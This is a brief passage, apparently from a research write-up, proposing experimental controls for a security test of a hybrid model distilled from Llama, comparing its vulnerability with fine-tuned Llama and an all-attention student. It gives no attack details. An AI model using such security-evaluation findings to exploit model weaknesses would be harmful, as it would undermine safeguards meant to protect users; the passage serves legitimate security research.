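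*Thinking Slow, Fast* also fine-tuned the original Llama models on the distillation data to keep the comparison of mathematical ability fair. The same control would be useful in a security test. If the fine-tuned Llama became as vulnerable as the hybrid, the training data would be the likely cause. If only the hybrid became more vulnerable, the likely cause would be the new layers or the distillation process. Distilling a second student that keeps all its attention layers would distinguish between those two causes.
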